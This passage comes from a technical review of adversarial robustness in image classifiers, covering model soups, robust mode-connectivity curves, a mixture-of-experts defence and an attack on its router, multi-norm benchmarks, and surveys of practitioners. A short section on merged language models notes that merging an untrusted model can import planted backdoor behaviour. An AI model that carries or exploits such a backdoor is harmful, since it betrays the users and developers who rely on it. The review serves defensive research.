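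They did this for ImageNet and seven variants of it. ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption, such as pixelation and JPEG compression, at five strengths. Other variants contain drawings, artworks or unusually difficult photographs. Conflict Stimuli combines the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For most sets, they used a sample of 1,000 labelled images. Further tests with random samples of different sizes showed that about 100 images were enough to find a good soup reliably.

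The table compares the soups with other methods, all using the same architecture. AdvProp trains one network on clean and attacked images, with separate normalisation layers for each. The last column is calculated from the individual scores.

| Method | Average of all eight sets | Conflict Stimuli | Average of the other seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 55.84% | 30.47% | 59.46% |
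| Adversarial training | 56.09% | 59.45% | 55.61% |
| AdvProp | 60.14% | 38.98% | 63.16% |
| Ensemble of the four networks | 60.02% | 56.02% | 60.59% |
| One soup for all sets | 59.46% | 38.52% | 62.45% |
| A separate soup for each set | 64.24% | 67.03% | 63.84% |
| One mixture of the two tokens | 61.23% | 40.00% | 64.27% |

Separate soups had the best overall average, four points above AdvProp, but most of that lead came from the Conflict Stimuli set. On the other seven sets, they led AdvProp by only 0.7 points, and a single mixture of Rebuffi and colleagues' two tokens did slightly better than the eight separate soups.

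All the best soups on Conflict Stimuli gave the clean-image network a weight of −0.4, the lowest value allowed. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting this network reduces the reliance on texture typical of ordinary networks and so makes the robust network rely more on shape. The selection used all 1,280 images in the set, leaving none for a separate test, but four weights that must add up to 1 can overfit only slightly.

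The best soup also depended on the type of corruption. For pixelated images it relied mainly on the l1 network, and for JPEG compression on the l-infinity network. As either corruption became stronger, the clean-image network's weight in the best soup fell.

The method therefore assumes that the developer knows a lot about the distortion. Someone has to collect examples of it and label them correctly, and the system has to detect when incoming images have that distortion so that it can use the right weights. When Croce and colleagues had to choose one soup for all eight sets, the average dropped from 64.24% to 59.46%.

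Unlike a corruption such as pixelation, an attacker can also respond to the developer's choice of weights by computing new adversarial examples against the adjusted soup. None of the eight sets contains perturbations made against the soups, so these results cannot show how well the adjustment would work against a new attack type.

### Curved paths between networks

Even when the straight line between two networks crosses a high barrier, a curved path can often avoid it. This property is called mode connectivity. A common choice of path is the quadratic Bézier curve

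φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and ω is a third set of parameters that bends the curve. The weights always add up to 1, so every point on the curve is a soup of three networks. Halfway along, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. To find the curve, the training program keeps θ₁ and θ₂ fixed. At each step it picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at that point, and adjusts ω to lower it.

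Networks along the curve can have a low loss on clean images and still be vulnerable to attack. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, found a barrier in the loss under attack on the path between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, found that the problem remains when both ends are robust. They used clean images to fit a curve between a network trained on l-infinity attacks and one trained on l2 attacks, and the networks in between had low accuracy under both attacks.

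They solved this by fitting the curve on adversarial examples from multi-steepest descent (MSD), which chooses among the norms at every step. The best network on the curve classified 48.19% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under l-infinity attack and 48.63% under l2 attack. A single network trained with MSD scored 48.57% and 45.92%. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to networks robust to l-infinity and l1 attacks.

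Wang and colleagues repeated the process to cover three attack types, taking good networks from two curves, training them further, and connecting them with a third curve. A version that needs less computation starts with one l-infinity network and fine-tunes it for five passes to make each of the l2 and l1 networks, much as Croce and colleagues do. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with an l2 budget of 1.

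| Method | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSD | 81.35% | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 38.35% |
| Repeated curves | 81.76% | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 41.47% |
| Repeated curves, cheaper version | 80.39% | 46.10% | 48.92% | 46.39% | 42.03% |

The curves improved union accuracy by three to four points, but the comparison favours them. The full version uses eight training runs of 50 passes each, 400 in total, while the MSD network had 200. Wang and colleagues count only 200 for their method because some of the runs can be done in parallel. Their results also contain an error. They report a union accuracy of 21.85% and an l1 accuracy of 16.61% for a network trained only on l-infinity attacks, but union accuracy cannot be higher than l1 accuracy.

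### Robust CurveMoE

A developer who picks one network from the curve discards the rest, although they have different strengths. Zhang and Wang's Robust CurveMoE (August 2026) keeps several of them. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses one version for each input. The construction has five steps:

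1. Train one network against l1 attacks and another against l-infinity attacks, and fit a curve between them on MSD examples.
2. Measure the accuracy of networks along the curve under l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Keep those whose worst accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the best worst-case accuracy on the curve.
3. From these, pick the best network for clean images and the best for each of the three attack types.
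4. Find the three layers that matter most under attack. Give each of them four experts, copied from the four chosen networks, and take all the other layers from one network on the curve.
5. Train the experts and routers together on clean images and MSD examples.

On the CIFAR-100 curve, the networks near each end were most resistant to the attack type used to train that end. Resistance to l2 attacks peaked at two points in between, although neither end was trained on l2 attacks. Zhang and Wang cut the time needed to fit the curve by 36% by updating only the 30% of its parameters with the largest initial gradients, which reduced accuracy by less than one point.

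They compared Robust CurveMoE with MSD and ERMC, an earlier method that uses a single network from a robust curve. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with the same attack budgets as for the CIFAR-10 soups.

| Method | Clean | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
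| Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |

Robust CurveMoE did best in every column. With experts in five layers instead of three, its union accuracy rose to 19.45%.

However, an attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang built an l-infinity attack that pushes the router towards the l1 expert, which is weaker against l-infinity perturbations, while making that expert misclassify the image. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 14.58%, compared with 19.71% under the l-infinity version of AutoAttack.

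This undermines the main result. The 14.58% appears to be for the complete network at the usual l-infinity budget. If so, the true union accuracy is at most that, which is below the scores of both earlier methods, neither of which has a router to attack. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy under the same attack was 38.18%, so the lead over ERMC's 37.52% shrinks from 2.1 points to at most 0.7.

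The router attack also shows why the second step excludes networks with a serious weakness. When Zhang and Wang widened the tolerance from 2 points to 10 on the ImageNet data, l-infinity accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.96% to 47.53%, but accuracy under the router attack fell from 38.18% to 15.67%. A developer who relied on AutoAttack would have chosen the much weaker version. AutoAttack probably misses the problem because its gradient attacks use gradients from the expert that the router has selected, which give little information about how to make the router choose another.

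### Merged language models

Developers also merge language models, usually to combine skills such as mathematics and programming. In *Mixup Model Merge*, Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) tested how well merged models cope with altered prompts. They took three models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, one each for following instructions, mathematics and code, and merged them in pairs. Their method draws the mixing ratio at random instead of fixing it beforehand. The models had to judge the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, while the attacks changed characters in the prompt, replaced words with similar ones, or added irrelevant sentences.

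The random ratio reduced the relative loss of accuracy in 11 of 18 comparisons. It helped in five of six cases against added sentences but in only two of six against changed characters. Some of the larger gains mean little, because the model with the fixed ratio performed poorly even without an attack. One scored 10.55% on the two-way sentiment task, far below chance. Another scored 45.54% on unaltered grammar prompts in two sets of tests and 72.87% in the third, although neither the model nor the task had changed.

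Zhou and colleagues did not attack the three original models, so their results do not show whether merging raises or lowers a language model's robustness. Merging a network from an untrusted source can also import planted behaviour. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes one such attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

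## Tests on attacks absent from training, and what practitioners face

Adversarial training protects mainly against the attack types the developer chose, but an attacker can use others. In a 2026 test, eleven public CIFAR-10 networks trained on l-infinity perturbations averaged 61% accuracy under l-infinity attack and less than 10% under l1 attack. In a benchmark with nine attack types, every network did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

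Ten-step adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, so training four teachers this way takes about 44 times as much as training one model ordinarily. In interviews and surveys, many engineers have said they lack the tools to protect their systems, and few have named adversarial examples as their main concern.

### Thirty-two attacks of five types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each network against one of five attack types and then tested it against all five: l1, l2, l-infinity and two that do not limit pixel changes directly.

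- The JPEG attack changes the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store an image, with a limit on the largest change to any of them.
- Elastic deformation moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The attacker chooses a small displacement for each pixel, and a blur smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together.

Six or seven budgets for each type, each twice the one before, gave 32 attacks in all.

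Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly to other attack types. Training on deformations with a budget of 4 or more generally made networks more accurate under large deformations but less accurate under all four other types. This pattern did not depend on how the researchers matched budgets across types, and testing only one budget per type could have missed it.

Kang and colleagues therefore give a rule for choosing the range of budgets. Training on the smallest budget should barely reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and the largest should either reduce accuracy substantially or confuse people. When they deliberately broke this rule, the l1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they had in the full results.

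Training on l2 perturbations was a better general choice than the more common l-infinity training. Across five pairs of budgets, the l2 networks were slightly less accurate under l-infinity attacks but more accurate under every other attack tested.

All the attacks were targeted, with the target picked at random from the 99 wrong classes. Networks resist such attacks more easily than untargeted ones, so the accuracies overstate how secure the networks are. The comparisons between attack types are more useful.

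Video classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) used two groups of attacks. One group changes pixel values within a limit, either everywhere or at a few scattered points. The other imitates physical objects by altering a rectangle in the picture or a frame around its border. Training on one attack gave some protection against the other attack in its group, but typically none against the other group.

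Their remedy gives the network separate normalisation layers for clean videos and for each group, and a small module selects the layers for each input. They report better results than ordinary joint training, including on attacks left out of training. An attacker might also target the selection module, as Zhang and Wang did with the router in Robust CurveMoE.

### Full, partial and no knowledge of the attacks

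Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, sort such tests by what the developer knows during training:

- With full knowledge, the developer can train on every attack in the test.
- With partial knowledge, the developer can train on only some of them.
- With no knowledge, the attacks in training and testing do not overlap. A developer might prepare for faint changes, for example, while the attacker covers part of the image with a patch.

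The union accuracies of methods such as MSD come from full-knowledge tests, where the developers trained on the same norms they tested. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge more realistic for image classifiers, since a system should also withstand attacks nobody has invented yet.

Their benchmark covers 16 CIFAR-10 networks and nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in total. Besides the three norms, the types include colour shifts, two JPEG attacks, elastic deformations and small movements of individual pixels (StAdv). The ninth type limits the change by LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two images look to a person. No network had trained on all of these attacks, and the one with the best average score had trained on less than 9% of them.

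The score for a single attack, the competitiveness ratio, is

100 × (accuracy of the tested network) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack)

If the specialist classifies 50% of the attacked images correctly and the tested network 30%, the score is 60. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy adjusts for how hard each attack is to resist.

The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. A specialist cannot exceed 100% accuracy, so even the network with the best worst-case score had at most 3.3% accuracy under the attack that produced that score, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The worst-case score is a harsh measure because it depends on only one of the 180 attacks, but an attacker could choose that one.

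Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. The best average scores were 38.48 on elastic deformations and 50.35 on StAdv. The three networks with the best worst-case scores were also less accurate on unmodified images, at about 72%, compared with 88.87% for the network with the best average score.

Dai and colleagues then trained their own ResNets on LPIPS attacks to test three design choices. Training with one million generated images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became weaker against elastic deformations. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because larger networks overfit the training attacks.

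They describe their best average score, 69.14, as better than any on the leaderboard. However, they tested these networks with weaker attacks than the leaderboard uses, and they say the scores are not directly comparable.

### Pre-training, architecture and training choices

Larger networks did better in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025), which studies the case where developers start from a pretrained network and have few images for their own task. It combines 40 pretrained networks (5 to 90 million parameters) with two training losses and three ways of fine-tuning, and tests each of the 240 combinations on six datasets: everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite photographs.

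All the fine-tuning used ten-step l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The tests covered 23 kinds of perturbation, made up of 11 common corruptions, such as snow, blur and JPEG compression, and AutoAttack's four attacks, each counted separately under three norms. The paper calls the test perturbations unseen, but the training included l-infinity attacks, so only two of the three norms, l1 and l2, were new.

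The table gives the choices that helped.

| Choice | Best option | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | TRADES | About equal to ordinary adversarial training for transformers |
| Architecture | Convolutional | Convolution combined with attention was best among small networks |
| Size | 80 to 90 million parameters | The largest size in the study |
| Fine-tuning | All parameters, 50 passes through the data | The most expensive option |
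| Pre-training, if fine-tuning is long | Ordinary training on a large labelled dataset | Pre-training on images with text also did well |
| Pre-training, if fine-tuning is limited | Adversarial training | Applies to 5 passes or to training only the last layer |

The best combination, a ConvNeXt with ordinary pre-training and TRADES fine-tuning, averaged 66% accuracy over the six datasets and five test conditions (clean images, the three norms and the corruptions). The best medium-sized network averaged 55% and the best small one 53%. The best average was about 41% with only 5 passes of fine-tuning, and about 43% with only the last layer trained.

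The result on adversarial pre-training is useful for anyone with little computing power. Brief fine-tuning changes little of the network, so the network presumably has to be robust from the start. This fits the work on model soups, in which brief adversarial fine-tuning did not work well on an ordinary network. But with 50 passes, the best adversarially pretrained combination came only ninth.

The study's advice to change the loss between pre-training and fine-tuning has less support. On five of the six datasets, the best adversarially pretrained network was fine-tuned with a different loss. But all these networks were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which performed better overall. If the two losses were equally good, TRADES would still do better on at least five of six datasets about 11% of the time.

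The study suggests saving time by training only the last layers of each candidate when comparing them, since the results predict those of full fine-tuning fairly well. This saves little computation, though, because every attack step still has to run through the whole network.

The disagreement with Dai and colleagues about network size probably comes from the different set-ups. They trained ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10, while *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used networks pretrained on large datasets. The tests also differed. The guide includes elastic distortion only as a random corruption, not as a deformation an attacker chose to cause an error, so its results cannot show whether a large pretrained network would resist the hardest attacks in MultiRobustBench.

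### Re-testing public networks under several norms

A developer can also download a robust network, but its published score usually covers one norm. In *Auto-ART*, the fall from the l-infinity score was 12.3 points for the average across norms and 23.5 points for the worst norm. (The abstract wrongly gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case.)

The true falls are probably much larger. The l1 tests used only EAD, an attack from 2017, with budgets of 1 to 10. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 public networks with newer attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, including 12 for l1. These attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, so one run gives the accuracy at every budget.

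Twelve of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on l-infinity attacks. One scored zero under all three norms, and the other eleven averaged 60.7% under l-infinity, 64.8% under l2 and 9.6% under l1. Their average accuracy fell about 51 points from l-infinity to l1, the worst norm, which is more than twice the drop in *Auto-ART*. The two studies used different sets of networks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

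The table shows five of the networks, by the first author of the work they come from.

| Network | Trained on | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang | l-infinity | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | l-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | l2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Jiang | l1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Maini | All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

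The two networks from Rade's group have the same architecture. Training on l2 instead of l-infinity lowered l-infinity accuracy by 13 points but raised the lowest score from 4.4% to 43.6%. All four networks trained on l2 had a lowest score above 27%, while none of those trained on l-infinity had a lowest score above 16%.

These results support what Kang's group found in 2019. A developer who can train on only one norm should consider l2, at least with these budgets. The lowest score of Rade's l2 network was even higher than that of Maini's network, which was trained on all three norms, although the two may differ in other ways. Each network's union accuracy may be lower than its lowest score.

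Networks that rank close together on an l-infinity leaderboard can also differ widely under other attacks. Two ImageNet networks from Chen and Debenedetti, both trained on l-infinity attacks, scored 45.3% and 46.1% under l-infinity attack. Under l2 they scored 4.8% and 25.6%, and under l1 8.1% and 36.1%.

The attack budget also affects how networks rank. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places. They recommend comparing accuracy over the full range of budgets. Their collection contains only gradient-based attacks, so it could overestimate the robustness of a network that masks its gradients.

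### The cost of training against more attacks

The developer has to spend computation on every attack type before knowing which ones attackers will use. If one unit of computation is a forward and a backward pass through the network for one image, ordinary training takes one unit per image in each round. Ten-step adversarial training takes eleven, ten to find the perturbation and one to update the parameters.

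| Training | Units per image and round |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 11 |
| 30-step adversarial training, as Kang's group used for elastic deformations | 31 |
| Ten steps for each of three norms, then an update on the worst result | about 31 |
| Four teachers, each with ten-step training | 44 |
| The four teachers and a ten-step student of the same size | about 56 |

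The last row adds 11 units for the student and about 1.3 for running the four teachers on each image, since a forward pass takes roughly a third of a unit. If ordinary training takes 5 hours on one GPU, ten-step adversarial training takes about 55 hours, and training the four teachers takes about 220. Using four GPUs would cut the teachers' training time to about 55 hours but would not reduce the total computation.

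The actual compute can be somewhat lower, because an attack step needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the parameters. An efficient program can therefore skip about a third of the work in each attack step, and ten-step training then takes about 7.7 units. Goldblum and colleagues' running times fit this range, with adversarially robust distillation taking 41 hours, about eight times as long as plain distillation.

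When the student is small, the teachers account for nearly all the compute. A WideResNet-34-10 needs about 71 times as much arithmetic per image as a MobileNetV2. Training four such teachers would take about 3,100 times as much compute as ordinary training of the student for the same number of rounds. Running them while the student learns would take about 95 times as much compute per image as the student's ordinary training, compared with 11 times for its own adversarial training. A developer can avoid training the teachers by using public robust networks, but most of the well-known ones were trained on l-infinity attacks.

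### Clean accuracy and the cost of testing

Adversarial training also causes errors on unmodified images, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The network from Mądry's group gave up 7.9 points of clean accuracy for 45.8% accuracy under PGD. Assume that an ordinary network fails under every attack and that all errors are equally costly. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall if attackers alter more than a share q of the inputs, where

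7.9 × (1 − q) = 45.8 × q

This gives q ≈ 15%, far more than most systems are likely to face. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.17%, or one input in 580. The calculation assumes that attackers use the same type of attack as in training. The benefit may be much smaller against another type, which would raise the threshold.

Thorough testing can cost nearly as much as training. Scionis and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes that AutoAttack needed per image. For Wang's network, the average was 1,324 under l1, 7,006 under l2 and 6,691 under l-infinity. Testing all three norms on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take about 150 million passes. Ten-step training on 50,000 images for 200 rounds takes about 220 million. (The comparison is rough, because a backward pass costs more than a forward one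 and Square Attack uses only forward passes.)

More robust networks take more computation to test, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the network. Testing a network with no robustness took 195 passes per image, while testing one with 77.1% accuracy took 7,566. Adaptive attacks add to this computation.

No test can cover every future attack, but a developer can leave one or two attack types out of training and test on them, as Lo and Patel did. It would make sense to leave out a deformation, because training on norm-bounded attacks protects poorly against deformations.

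### What engineers report

Recent surveys of engineers are small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 12 professionals about their background and their concern over attacks on machine learning. The researchers recruited some of them at a 2023 security conference, so the answers may date from that year. Eight had worked with neural networks, and four of those saw possible security issues in convolutional networks.

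Kakkad and colleagues conclude that concern is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The evidence for this contrast is weak. The two tests for a security background gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning gave 0.056 and 0.101. With only 12 people and six such tests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The most detailed figures come from Microsoft. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. All 28 called the security of their AI systems important, but only five said that they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked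 the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28.)

The interviewers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical-world adversarial examples. The published answers total 29, although each organisation could pick only one.

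*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also reports that most research on attacks concerns adversarial examples, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. It cites a study in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about.

Many of the people interviewed knew little about adversarial examples, so their low ranking of these attacks does not show that the risk is low. Laboratory experiments show that someone with enough access can fool a network, but not that anyone will try, so they do not show that the risk is high for a particular business either.

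A network's robustness depends on how a developer trains it. In experiments, networks with ordinary training often score 0% under PGD, whatever library they come from. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts mistakenly expected the algorithms in TensorFlow, PyTorch and similar libraries to be secure against attack already.

Practitioners face obstacles besides a lack of knowledge. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 industrial practitioners and found that organisations used more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners and identified three barriers: too little motivation and training from the employer, difficulty in judging the risk, and company goals that favour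 other work. Under these conditions, it is hard to justify a defence that multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers clean accuracy.

In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners often described whole pipelines with several uses of machine learning, whereas research usually concerns a single model. More than a third of them felt insecure about adversarial machine learning. Participants in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) particularly valued the simplicity and ease of use of a proposed protocol for safeguarding models in software. Their approval suggests what engineers would be willing to adopt, but it does not show whether the protocol makes a system harder to attack.
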